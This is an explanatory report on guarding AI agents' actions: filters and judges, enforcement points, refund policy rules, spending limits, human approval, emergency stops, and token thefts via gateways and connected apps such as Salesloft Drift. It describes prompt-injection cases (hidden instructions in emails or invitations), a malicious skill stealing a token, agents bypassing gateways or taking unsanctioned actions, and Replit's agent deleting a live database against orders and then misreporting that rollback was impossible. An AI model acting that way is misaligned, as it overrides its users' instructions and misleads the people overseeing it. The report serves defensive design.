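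A cheap filter can also select calls for a more expensive check. At the prices Waibl and colleagues recorded, judging all one million calls with GPT-5.2 would cost about $1,050 a month, while judging only the 10,000 or so that the filter flags would cost about $10. The time saved may matter more. GPT-5.2 took 1.25 seconds per prompt, so judging each of the refund's three tool calls would add nearly four seconds to a task that takes under fifteen, while Prompt Guard 2 would add about a tenth of a second.

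A judge that catches 90 per cent of the harmful calls it receives and wrongly flags 4 per cent of the others would give the company eight or nine real alerts and about 400 false ones. Those rates are close to AlignmentCheck's better result on AgentDojo. About one alert in fifty would be real, which a small team could tolerate. This optimistically assumes that calls that look harmless to the filter are no more likely than others to look harmless to the judge.

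The drawback of this arrangement is that the judge never receives an attack that the filter has passed. The filter should therefore have a low threshold, so that it misses few attacks and the judge can reject the extra false alarms. The company also has to decide what happens when a check fails to finish. In the November 2026 tests of small guardrail models, one set-up treated a cut-off answer as "harmless". Attacks tended to cause the cut-offs, so its detection rate fell to 55 per cent.

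The shop also doesn't have to block every customer email the classifier flags. It can let the agent read a flagged email and draft a reply, but hold any refund until a person approves it. A false alarm then makes an honest customer wait an hour, so the shop can tolerate many more false alarms.

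## Guardrails that decide whether an action may happen

An action guardrail checks a tool call that an agent proposes, such as a refund, against a written rule, whereas a content guardrail checks content such as a customer's email. The action guardrail then allows the call, refuses it, limits it or holds it for a person to review. This happens at the enforcement point, a place in the software that every call has to pass through. A call refused there has no effect.

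An instruction in an agent's prompt cannot block an action. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then reported that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin found that it worked. The agent was able to delete the data because its access permitted it and no barrier separated it from the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced automatic separation of development and live databases.

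*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists deleted production databases and emptied inboxes among the reasons companies hesitate to rely on agents. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) explains that better prompts don't solve the problem, because a prompt can ask an agent to respect a budget but can't stop it from overspending.

### Four places to stop a call

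Since the 1970s, security engineers have judged enforcement points by three conditions. The check must run on every action, the program it controls must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to examine completely. The shop could stop a refund in four places, none of which easily meets all three conditions.

| Place | Does every call pass through it? | Can the agent alter it? | Can the company examine it? |
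|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own code | Only calls made through that code | Often, if the agent can edit files or run commands | Yes, if the checks are short and separate |
| An MCP gateway | Only if no other route works | Not without access to the gateway's settings | The rules, but the gateway itself is a large program |
| The SaaS product's permissions | Yes, within that product | Not without administrator rights | Only the settings |
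| The payment or database system itself | Yes | Not without administrator rights | Yes for the company's own database, no for a vendor's |

Checks in the agent's code are easy to add, but actions can easily bypass them. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* (Levine, Lejeail and Mooney) describes a malicious "skill", a package of instructions for Claude Code. The skill sent the user's GitHub token to an attacker while Claude Code was still preparing the text for the model. The model then refused to run the skill, but the attacker already had the token. A check on the model's tool calls would never have received the command that sent it.

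*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) addresses the third condition. The system makes its decisions in a small core written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. The Python code around the core has no such proofs, and an agent that can run arbitrary Python could get past the barrier between it and the core.

A gateway runs outside the agent, so the agent can't edit it but may be able to bypass it. Levine and colleagues at Datadog found that some of the company's agents contacted model providers directly instead of using the approved gateway. Agents can bypass a gateway for tools in the same way. One remedy is to give only the gateway credentials for the payments product, so that direct calls fail. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) recommends that a gateway or similar broker add a short-lived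 credential only after the check succeeds, so the model never handles a reusable one.

The product's own permissions are harder to bypass, but they are often coarse. A role may allow all refunds or none. The payments system can be more precise because it has the current balance and can check a limit in the same step that moves the money. However, it usually has no information about why the agent requested the refund.

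*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Dolabehera Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, finds throughout that a check close to the model has more information about the task but less power to enforce a decision, while the reverse is true of a check close to the resource. The review recommends using several layers of checks. For the shop, that could mean detailed rules at the gateway and a simple cap in the payments product.

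### One decision about £180

The enforcement point often doesn't hold the rules itself. It sends the details of the call to a policy service, which returns a verdict. AuthZEN, a specification from the OpenID Foundation, standardises this exchange. Here are the details for the refund, with invented values:

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | refund-support | The agent's credential |
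| Action and order | `issue_refund`, order 58213 | The tool call |
| Amount and destination | £180, card ending 4410 | The tool call |
| Original payment | £180, card ending 4410 | The order database |
| Already refunded on this order | £0 | The payments product |
| Agent's refunds so far today | £1,240 | The policy service's own counter |

The policy service goes down the shop's rules and applies the first line that matches:

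```
1  refuse  if the destination is not the card that paid for the order
2  refuse  if refunds on the order + this amount > price paid
3  hold    if this amount > £200
4  hold    if the agent's refunds today + this amount > £2,000
5  allow   if the agent is refund-support and the action is issue_refund
6  refuse  everything else
```

The refund passes the first four lines, and line 5 allows it. The service records the verdict, the line, the version of the rules, the inputs and the trace ID. From this record, an investigator can see that the refund brought the day's total to £1,420 and rerun the decision to check it.

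If a hidden line in the email had told the agent to send the money elsewhere, line 1 would have blocked the call, whether or not the service recognised the email as an attack. Surapani and colleagues make the same point with a calendar assistant that reads an invitation with instructions to email salary details to an outside address. The enforcement point blocks the email because the user asked only for a summary of the week's meetings.

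The rules would still allow a refund for the wrong order, as long as the money went back to the card that paid for it. The shop could require the sender's email address to match the one on the order, but that would delay customers who write from a different address.

The order of the lines matters, because the service would allow every refund if line 5 came first. *Agentao* (2026), a design for running agents, puts unconditional refusals at the top for this reason. *AESP* (2026), a design for agents that make payments, instead approves a request if any of the agent's active policies permits it. Adding a stricter policy therefore doesn't restrict the agent while a looser one is still active.

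Line 2 can allow a double refund when the payments product is slow. If the agent tries again before the first refund appears in the records, the service still finds £0 refunded and allows a second £180. *ToolFence* (2026) prevents this by reserving one use of a permission before it sends the call. Agenra also deducts the use first, and does not restore it if the call fails. This prevents double payment, but a person must then release any refund that actually failed.

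The policy service may also fail to answer. If the enforcement point then allows calls, the limits no longer apply, and anyone who can overload the service can switch off the guardrail. If the enforcement point refuses calls, a fault in that one service stops all the agents. The choice should depend on the action. The shop can hold refunds in a queue, since a customer can wait an hour, and still let the agent look up opening hours.

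Software may not fail in the way its designers intended. LiteLLM, which makes a widely used gateway, reports that in April 2026 its program froze, typically for 30 to 120 seconds, when it briefly lost its database, although it was designed to keep running. The system supervising the program treated it as failed and shut it down. A company can find such faults by switching off its own policy service when traffic is low and checking what its agents can still do.

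### Permissions that fit the task

Bhushan describes a cybersecurity exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 times. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. They didn't have to break out of the test environment to do this, because they could already do more than their task called for.

A narrow permission limits the action, the record, the amount and the time. The July 2026 version of MCP lets an agent start with a limited token and request wider access only when an operation needs it. Expiry times help less than they seem to. If a refund takes fifteen seconds and the token lasts an hour, the token remains usable for more than 59 minutes after the work is done. A permission for one refund on order 58213 can't be used again once that refund is made.

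Narrow permissions are harder to write for an agent that does whatever its user asks. Sapien, which Tiffany and colleagues built at Google, has a language model write a new policy for each task. The model receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, and it finishes before the agent reads anything else. For "refund the person who sent me money last week", the policy makes the agent list the transactions first. It then allows a payment only if the recipient is a sender on that list and the amount also appears there. A hidden instruction in a transaction note can't change the policy. A vague request still produces a loose policy. If the user asks the agent to reply to Bob and there are emails from two Bobs, Sapien permits a reply to either one.

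This method needs a request from someone the company trusts, but the shop's support agent gets its requests from strangers. The shop's staff therefore have to write the rules in advance, which is practical because the agent has one job.

Fixed rules can also solve the problem with giving such an agent no more privileges than a stranger. The agent can have permission to request a refund, as any customer may. The email may influence that request, but ordinary code decides whether to issue the refund, using rules the email can't change. Surapani and colleagues recommend a similar separation for agents in general, in which an agent that has read outside text needs fresh authorisation before it changes anything.

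### Security and completed tasks

A guardrail that refused every call would be perfectly secure, so a useful test must also measure whether the agent completes its tasks. Tiffany and colleagues compared Sapien with no policy and with an allowlist of the tools permitted for each task. They used AgentDojo's short tasks and Toolathlon's longer tasks, which span 32 applications.

| Measure | No policy | Allowlist | Sapien |
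|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attacks ruled out | 0% | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| AgentDojo: tasks lost, out of 97 | – | 0–2 | 1–5 |
| AgentDojo: average time per task | 12–62 s | 30–62 s | 66–144 s |
| Toolathlon: attacks ruled out | 0% | 32% | 65% |
| Toolathlon: average time per task | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |

The ranges cover four models, and the Toolathlon figures come from Gemini 3.8 Flash. On Toolathlon, Sapien's success rate was within 4 per cent of the unrestricted agent's. That is a small loss compared with the effect of the text filter PIGuard, which nearly halved an agent's success rate on AgentDojo.

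The security test was also unusually strict. The attacker was assumed to control the agent already, and an attack counted as successful if the policy permitted any series of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. One goal was to change a candidate's rejection to a strong recommendation in a summary of interview feedback. Over 80 per cent of the attacks that remained possible depended on meaning, usually that of text the agent was allowed to write. Limits on tools, recipients and file names don't control what that text says.

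Refusals can also stop legitimate work. On AgentDojo, Sapien refused at least one call in 20 of the 388 runs, and 11 of those 20 failed. Some policies specified the wrong data, such as "London Luxury Hotel" where the database had "London Luxury".

Sapien spends most of its extra time writing the policy, which took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task. That would be far too long for a refund that takes fifteen seconds. Each fixed check took less than a millisecond, so the shop's six lines would add almost no delay.

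*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses small pieces of Python to check a call's arguments and the state of the database. These checks can raise task success because they block wrong changes that the agent could not have repaired later.

Editing the rules can break tasks that used to work, even when the edit only loosens a permission. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues give an example in which an agent may delete A once and B once, and the system searches its permissions in order, starting with the one for B. If someone extends that first permission to cover either item, deleting A uses it up. The agent can then no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time. Agenra checks for such problems before a change takes effect. Of 51 sample changes, it approved all 21 that kept existing tasks working and none of the 30 that broke one.

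### Fifty exports of 200 records

Suppose a company lets its agents export up to 500 customer records per call. An agent could then export 10,000 records in fifty calls of 200 each, without any call exceeding the limit.

A cumulative limit of 2,000 records a day stops this. The first ten exports bring the total to 2,000. The eleventh would make it 2,200, so the policy service refuses it. The rule is one line long, but most of the difficulty is in keeping the count it requires.

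Two agents can exceed a limit together if they make requests at the same moment. If the total stands at 1,800 and each agent requests 200 records, the service may check both requests against 1,800 and allow both. Peng tested this fault with 256 transfers competing for a budget that had room for 50. Two ordinary set-ups, which checked each request against the current total and then made the payment, let through about 80. Peng's system, MasuGate, checks the total and makes the payment inside one database transaction, and it let through exactly 50.

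This protection need not reduce the amount of useful work. In a simulated purchasing department, MasuGate completed an average of 70.6 purchases per run, all valid. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit completed 71.6, of which 59.0 were valid. The simulation followed a script and used no language model, so it tests the counting, not how real agents behave. The method also works only if the system that holds the data supports it, which a SaaS customer may not be able to arrange.

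If a daily limit of 2,000 records resets at midnight, an agent can export 2,000 records at 23:59 and another 2,000 two minutes later. A rolling 24-hour total prevents this, but it still permits 10,000 records over five days, so AESP also keeps weekly and monthly totals. It also counts payments that it has reserved but not yet made.

The limit should also cover the parent agent and all its copies combined, or the customer database as a whole. If the agent starts forty copies of itself and each has its own limit, together they can export 80,000 records. Sapien's policies wouldn't help here, because each one governs a single task and would treat fifty tasks with one export each as separate work.

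A cumulative limit will also block some legitimate requests, such as an annual mailing to 5,000 customers. Holding an export that exceeds the limit for a person to review is often better than blocking it.

Counting does not address facts that become sensitive when combined. An assistant with access to a manager's calendar, location and email may work out that the manager is ill, even though no single record contains that fact. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of controls and found none that sets a task-based limit on what an agent may learn in total. Of their seven requirements for agent authorisation, existing methods meet this one least.

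### Asking a person

The main objection to using human approval as a safeguard for anything a rule can't judge is NIST's warning that people may click "allow" without reading. Surapani and colleagues agree that too many requests lead to mechanical approval, but they give no figure for how often this happens and describe the right balance as an open research question.

A company can measure how often its own reviewers approve bad requests by planting some that a careful reviewer would reject, such as a refund larger than the price paid. The payments product must be set to refuse these requests even if a reviewer approves them. If reviewers approve 12 out of 20, the approval step is stopping fewer than half of the obvious errors, and it will probably do worse on subtle ones.

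Defenders of approval reply that companies should keep it for rare and costly actions. Reviewing 400 refunds a day at 30 seconds each would take three hours and 20 minutes, and the reviewer's attention would fade long before the end. If only the 12 refunds above £200 need approval, the work takes six minutes. An attacker who knows the threshold will ask for £199, so the shop's rules also hold any refund that would take the day's total above £2,000.

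The approval request should contain enough information for the reviewer to judge the action. Surapani and colleagues want it to include the action, its destination, the details, the data involved and the sources that influenced the agent. The reviewer should be able to approve the call once, edit it, narrow it or refuse it. "Refund £640 to the card that paid for order 58377; the customer's third claim this month" is easier to judge than "Allow this action?"

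The approval should then apply only to what the reviewer read. Agenra makes each approval valid for a single use on one exact call, so an agent can't get a harmless message approved and then send an edited one. Agenra can't verify that the reviewer judged well.

An approval can also come too late, such as when a manager approves a purchase after another agent has spent the remaining budget. Checking the budget again before paying prevents the overspend but wastes the manager's decision. In Peng's tests, which deliberately had other purchases competing for the same money, a second check cancelled every pending approval, while reserving the money when the request went to the manager preserved them all. Nobody else can use reserved money, so an unanswered request should expire.

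### Undo and emergency stop

Some actions need no approval step because the company can reverse them. If the customer database keeps deleted records for 30 days, the company can restore those an agent deletes by mistake with little disruption. The agent must not have access to the retained copies, or one faulty task could destroy the records and their copies. A simpler option is to let the agent archive records but not delete them.

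Nobody can undo a sent email, and recovering a refund requires the customer's cooperation. A short delay before either goes out gives people time to cancel it. For example, if the payments product holds each refund for ten minutes, a person who notices a run of odd refunds can cancel them at no cost.

An emergency stop has to work in the middle of a task. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system, and Surapani and colleagues point out that a consent screen at the start doesn't achieve this. Ending the agent's process may not be enough either, because scripts it has already scheduled will still run and copies of it may continue on other machines.

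Refusing all of the agent's calls at the enforcement point is usually the fastest way to stop it, because a revoked token may keep working until it expires. Staff can then revoke the tokens, cancel scheduled jobs and shut down any copies of the agent. Surapani and colleagues consider reliably stopping every sub-agent and pending call an unsolved problem, so a company should rehearse a shutdown with its own agents and check for activity afterwards.

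Stopping an agent also leaves work half done. If the shop's agent is stopped just after it issues the refund, the customer has both the money and the broken coffee machine, and no courier is coming to collect it. Someone has to go through the traces and finish or reverse each open task.

### When the gateway is the target

A gateway attracts attackers because it holds credentials for many systems. LiteLLM's gateway relays requests from applications to model providers, and the company also offers an MCP gateway. In March 2026, attackers used Trivy, a compromised security tool in LiteLLM's development process, to obtain a token for publishing LiteLLM. They used the token to put two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the code ran on installation and stole credentials and files.

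PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in the two hours and 32 minutes before it quarantined the files. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives a shorter exposure of about 40 minutes and says the official ready-packaged version was unaffected. There were fewer victims than downloads because automated systems install the same package repeatedly.

PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version automatically. It advises companies to pin the exact version and hash they use, and to wait about three days before accepting a new release. The wait also delays urgent security fixes, so those need a separate process.

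LiteLLM strengthened its release process after March, but on 21 October 2026 that process built, signed and published another malicious version. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that the company had exposed in a public repository in May. The company removed the file at the time but never revoked the key (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The security firm Wiz estimated that the malicious version was downloaded about 49,000 times. Checking the signature would not have exposed it, because LiteLLM's own system had signed it. Since it was on PyPI for only about two hours, users who waited three days before installing new releases would have avoided it.

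A gateway can leak credentials without being attacked. LiteLLM disclosed in March that its logs could include plain-text API keys when certain custom guardrails ran, and that the keys could pass into customers' OpenTelemetry traces. Anyone with permission to read those traces could then have used the keys.

The shop should therefore assume that someone may steal its gateway's credentials. If those credentials can issue unlimited refunds, the gateway's rules offer no protection, because the thief can call the payments product directly. But if the payments product itself caps refunds at £2,000 a day and pays only to the original card, the thief can still issue unwanted refunds up to that cap but can't easily collect the money.

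## When outside agents hold keys to company data

A thief may be able to steal the shop's data without attacking the shop, because other firms can also hold keys to that data. Suppose the shop connects an outside firm's chat agent to its customer database so that website visitors can ask about their orders. The firm stores a token for the database on its own servers, and anyone who breaks into those servers can copy the token. The chat agent is a connected app, meaning an outside application or agent that holds tokens for a company's SaaS accounts.

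The vendor runs the chat agent, so the shop controls only the access token, which it can grant, narrow or withdraw. When a visitor asks about a parcel, the vendor can keep a trace of the agent's steps, but the shop's database log records only that the chat app read order 58213 at 14:06. If the app reads forty other orders a minute later, the shop can see from its log which orders the app read and when, but not why.

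### From consent to revocation

Connecting an app starts in the same way as giving an agent delegated access, but the access can last much longer:

1. An employee signs in to the SaaS product that holds the data and approves the scopes the app is requesting, such as reading contacts or sending email. This approval is called consent.
2. The SaaS product issues the vendor an access token, which opens the data for a limited time, and often a refresh token, which lasts longer.
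3. When the access token expires, the vendor exchanges the refresh token for a new one. The employee doesn't have to be present.
4. Access ends when someone revokes the tokens. Depending on the product, this could be the employee, an administrator or either vendor.

Because the vendor can use a refresh token to keep renewing the access token, one click can give an app access for months or years. A thief who steals an access token might be able to use it for an hour, but one who steals a refresh token can keep getting new access tokens until someone revokes the refresh token. Some products also require the app's own secret for each renewal, but a thief who has broken into the vendor may have copied that too.

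How quickly a revocation takes effect depends on how the product checks tokens. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft of NIST's guidance, explains that some systems ask a central server whether a session is still valid, so an administrator can end it immediately. Others check a signed token that contains everything they need, without contacting the server. This handles large numbers of requests better, but the system may accept a revoked token until it expires.

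Products also differ in which tokens they cancel. A draft standard, the IETF's *Global Token Revocation* (2026), requires a server to revoke all of a user's active refresh tokens when it receives a revocation request for that user. In Oracle's marketing software, Eloqua, however, renewing an access token stopped cancelling the old one immediately in May 2026, and the old token now stays valid until its original expiry, according to Oracle's *Product Notice*. Customers should therefore ask each vendor how long a copied token could keep working, and test the answer with a token of their own.

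### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its vendor, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' Salesforce accounts. In August 2025, someone used those tokens to steal data from Salesforce customers. SC Media's *Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks affected by Salesloft Drift attack campaign* reports that more than 700 organisations were affected.

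The break-in started months earlier. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, an investigation found that someone had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where it kept its code, between March and June. The intruder downloaded code and added a guest user, then got into Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the tokens. The safety of customers' Salesforce data therefore also depended on Salesloft's cloud. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that most customers probably thought of Drift as an approved app inside Salesforce.

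Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) date the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August in Google's first-hand report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. They conclude that the thief mainly wanted credentials, and searched the stolen data for passwords and for keys to AWS and Snowflake, a data-storage service. The thief did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce itself.

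One of the victims, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, published a detailed timeline. It used Drift to let website visitors contact the company, and Salesforce to store support cases. These are the main calls that Cloudflare (2025) found in its Salesforce account:

| Time (UTC) | What the thief did |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | Logged in and listed every type of record |
| 13 August, 19:33 | Looked up how support cases are structured, then ran a broad query on them |
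| 14 August, 00:17 | Counted accounts, contacts and users |
| 14 August, 11:09 | Checked that this was a live system, then looked up its usage limits |
| 16 August, 19:28 | Counted the support cases |
| 17 August, 11:11 | Logged in from a new address and exported the text of the cases in under three and a half minutes |
| 17 August, 11:15 | Deleted the export job |

Salesforce held the logs that could have shown the misuse. Deleting the job didn't erase them, so Cloudflare could still reconstruct the theft. Larsen and colleagues advise victims to check Salesforce's event logs for unusual activity by the Drift account and to ask Salesforce support for the exact queries. A customer without the paid logging add-on would have depended heavily on Salesforce support for this information.

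Salesloft's record of Drift's conversations would not have exposed the thief by itself, because the thief called Salesforce directly. Comparing it with Salesforce's log, which belonged to a different company, could have exposed the thief by showing that no visitor's question had led to those calls.

Restricting where the token worked would have stopped these calls. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that someone also tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account, but failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. Okta has a commercial interest in telling this story, but Cloudflare's timeline supports the point because it shows that the thief used addresses at the hosting companies AWS and DigitalOcean.

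A second limit is on the data the token could reach. Customers sometimes paste keys into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and found no suspicious use. Removing such keys from old cases would have made the export less useful to the thief.

### Vercel and Context.ai

In June 2025, Context.ai released a consumer product whose AI agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. At least one employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, signed up with a work account and granted the "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Vercel itself was not a customer.

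The security company Trend Micro traces the breach to password-stealing malware at Context.ai around February 2026. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment, hired investigators, informed one customer and shut the environment down. In April, information from Vercel helped Context.ai discover that the intruder had probably also copied users' OAuth tokens, which the shutdown could not take back.

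According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and reached internal systems. There the attacker read customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program loads when it runs and often include passwords and API keys. Neither company's statement explains how the attacker used a token to gain control of the whole Google account.

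Three companies held useful records. Vercel could have seen in Google Workspace's list of connected apps that an employee had given Context.ai broad access, months before anyone misused it. Context.ai's server logs covered the theft of the tokens. Vercel's logs recorded each time someone read an environment variable, and a wider search of those logs later identified a few more victims. Vercel could have used only the list of apps to spot the risk before the attack, and only if someone had considered that access a problem.

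The most useful limit would have been requiring an administrator to approve any app that requests broad access. Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant that access alone. Context.ai has an interest in sharing the blame, but only Vercel's administrators could have set that rule. Another limit partly worked. Vercel lets customers mark variables as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading the values later, and the variables it reported stolen lacked that mark.

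Stolen keys caused both breaches. The companies' accounts don't describe a model misbehaving or following a hidden instruction, and the thief's calls would never have passed through a content guardrail on Drift's chat agent. The same method works against ordinary software. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) describes attackers who stole tokens that autumn from Gainsight, a maker of customer-management software, and used them on Salesforce accounts. But agents can increase the damage from such a theft, because an assistant meant to work across email, files and calendars needs broader permissions than an app with one narrow job.

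### A valid token in the wrong hands

A stolen token still passes the checks it passed before the theft, so a customer has to look for changes in how someone uses it. Cloudflare's timeline and list of warning signs include several such changes.

| Sign | The thief's calls at Cloudflare | When the sign fails |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Addresses at AWS and DigitalOcean | The thief works from the vendor's own servers |
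| Program name | Names such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher" | The thief copies the real app's name |
| Volume | The text of all the support cases in one export | The real app also makes large exports, or the thief takes a little each day |
| Type of query | Listing record types, counting records, checking limits | The real agent explores data in the same way |
| Hour | Evenings, nights and a Sunday morning | The real agent works around the clock |

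Origin is the most useful of these signs because a customer can use it to block calls as well as raise alerts. Any rule based on it has to list exact addresses, though. Drift and one of the thief's machines both ran on AWS, so a rule that accepted all of AWS would have let the thief in. Okta notes that Salesloft and Gainsight had both published their address ranges before the attacks.

A new type of query is a good sign of misuse in traditional software, which tends to repeat the same few requests. An app that has only ever created support cases has no reason to start counting users. An AI agent writes new queries to suit each question, so starting to count users may be normal for it. The time of a query is even weaker evidence of misuse for a website's chat agent, since visitors can write at any hour.

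Earlier signs are more useful because they leave more time to respond. An alert about the unfamiliar address on 12 August would have given Cloudflare 21 hours before the first broad query and more than four days before the main export. An alert about the export itself would have left about three minutes, so only an automatic limit could have stopped it.

Sometimes no analysis of the customer's log can tell a thief from the agent. Suppose the shop's chat agent reads about 300 orders a day, normally varying by 40 either way. A thief working from the vendor's servers, with the vendor's own program, could read 30 extra orders a day, or 900 a month, without leaving that range. Each log entry would have the right address, app and kind of query.

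The vendor might still notice that no visitor had asked about those orders, unless the thief could also alter the vendor's records. The shop's best protection is to limit what the app can read. If the token gave access only to orders from the past 30 days, neither the agent nor the thief could read older ones.

### What a customer can demand

A customer has to negotiate with two vendors, because the SaaS product accepts the token and the app's vendor stores it. The customer needs the SaaS product to provide logs that the customer's own software can collect automatically. Okta requires critical SaaS suppliers to provide such logs, with full context for each event. For a connected app, that context should include at least the app, the address, the query and the number of records returned. Cloudflare acknowledges that logs of traffic between two outside companies can be hard to obtain, but considers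 them essential.

An outside app can be restricted to known IP addresses only if its vendor publishes the addresses it uses and the SaaS product rejects calls from anywhere else. Salesforce supports this for connected apps, but Okta complains that many SaaS vendors do not. Restricting an app is easier than restricting employees, because software usually connects from a small, stable set of addresses. Okta had to route all its employees' traffic through a private network before it could restrict them this way.

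A customer can also ask for tokens bound to a particular machine or program, through Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession or through mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates when they connect. Both methods depend on a secret key, which a thief could steal along with the token if the vendor stored them together. Special hardware can prevent anyone from copying the key, but an intruder who controls the vendor's server may still be able to use it there.

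Notice periods affect how quickly a customer can clean up. Salesloft revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August and published a notice, but Cloudflare did not hear directly that it was affected until 23 August, six days after the export. If a contract had required notice within 24 hours of the revocation, Cloudflare could have started replacing the exposed keys about two days sooner, though the notice would not have prevented the theft.

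If a contract requires notice of a breach only after a vendor confirms that a customer is affected, the vendor can investigate for weeks before saying anything. Context.ai didn't discover the probable token theft until a month after it found the intruder. It would be safer to start the notice period when an intruder gets into any system that stores customers' tokens. That would not have helped Vercel, which had no contract with Context.ai because an employee had signed up independently. For apps that employees sign up for themselves, a company has to rely on its own rules about who may consent to an app's access.

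The customer can take some protective steps without either vendor's agreement. After the breach, Cloudflare disconnected all outside apps from Salesforce, reconnected them with new secrets and began replacing those secrets weekly. Weekly replacement limits how long a stolen secret works, but a thief may need only minutes to use it.

### What NIST's guidance adds

NIST and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published their final guidance on protecting tokens on 15 September 2026. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for US federal agencies and their cloud suppliers, but NIST's Ryan Galluzzo recommends it to anyone who uses tokens to manage access (quoted in gHale, 2026, *Protecting Online Identity, Access Tokens*).

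*CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the guidance's main technical rules. Access tokens should last no more than an hour, and systems must reject expired ones. Each token must name its audience, the service it is meant for, so that nobody can use it at another. Systems must never write tokens to logs, a rule that addresses the kind of leak LiteLLM disclosed, in which API keys could end up in customers' traces.

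These rules would have done little to stop the Drift thefts. An hour is long enough for a three-minute export, and the thief used Salesforce tokens at Salesforce, where they were valid. The guidance focuses heavily on signing keys, the secret keys that services use to create tokens, because the two incidents that prompted it involved forgery. In one, attackers used a stolen signing key to make their own tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. The Drift thief stole genuine tokens instead.

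The NIST and CISA guidance on token theft is more relevant to connected apps. Pogorelec (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*, reports that the guidance also covers revocation, logging and protection against the reuse of stolen tokens. Under the guidance, cloud providers must protect keys and offer security settings, while customers must configure those settings and review permissions. A buyer can use this division of work when negotiating a contract, and ask a vendor to explain any protection it doesn't offer.

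The December 2025 draft also makes a strong case for access to logs. Galluzzo and Regenscheid write that in many real cases, people could detect token misuse only by analysing account activity and the cloud provider's logs. They therefore ask providers to be open about their systems and the data those systems generate.

The guidance applies to agents that use signed tokens, but Mascellino notes that it leaves out the wider risks of agents' access, for which NIST and CISA are still writing guidelines. It also focuses on tokens signed in a particular way, so it does not fully cover the plain API keys many agents use.

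### Why vendors disclose less than customers want

After the Drift breach, Salesloft did not immediately explain how the intruder got into its GitHub account or why the company stored the tokens in its cloud environment. CyberScoop reports that Salesloft was still withholding such details while the security firm Mandiant checked the quality of the investigation.

When a vendor is unsure how far a theft extends, it should tell customers that they may be affected, even though there is a reasonable case for waiting because early findings can be wrong. Google's first report on Drift, on 26 August, repeated Salesloft's view that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days later, Google confirmed that the thief had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and told customers to treat every token connected to Drift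 as potentially stolen. Some customers may have done nothing for those two days because of the earlier assurance.

Vendors have other reasons to limit what they share, even when nothing has gone wrong. A complete trace may reveal instructions and methods that a competitor might copy, and server logs can mix several customers' data. A precise description of an unfixed weakness could help other attackers. Vendors may also fear lawsuits or lost sales, though these reasons are less persuasive to customers.

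A customer first needs to know which of its tokens the vendor held, when the intruder had access to them, and which addresses the intruder used. Most of these concerns don't apply to those facts, which a vendor can provide without revealing its code or another customer's data. It can explain the cause later. On 19 April, Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's app so that other companies could search for it. About seven hours later, it published its account of how the attack began.

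## When a company's agents act on other people's systems

When the shop's support agent asks the courier's agent to collect a parcel, it is acting outside the shop's own systems. The shop can read, hold or block the request before it goes out. After that, the courier's software determines what happens, who else receives the customer's address and how long the courier keeps it. The last evidence the shop has is the courier's reply. Switching off the shop's agent won't cancel a booking the courier has already accepted.

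How much control a company loses depends on its relationship with the other party. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by the Australian government, distinguishes three levels of shared governance. An organisation that governs every agent can change or stop any of them. Organisations that work together under agreed rules, as the shop and the courier do under their contract, give up that power over each other's agents. On the open internet, no authority governs all the agents. A company whose purchasing agent orders from an unfamiliar website may not even have a prior contract to rely on.

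### Controls at the exit

A company can still decide where its agents' traffic may go. The simplest method is an allowlist, in which a firewall or proxy lets the agent reach certain addresses and blocks all others. The shop's support agent needs only four destinations: the model provider, the customer database, the payments product and the courier. If a hidden instruction in an email leads the agent to try to send customer data anywhere else, the firewall or proxy blocks the connection.

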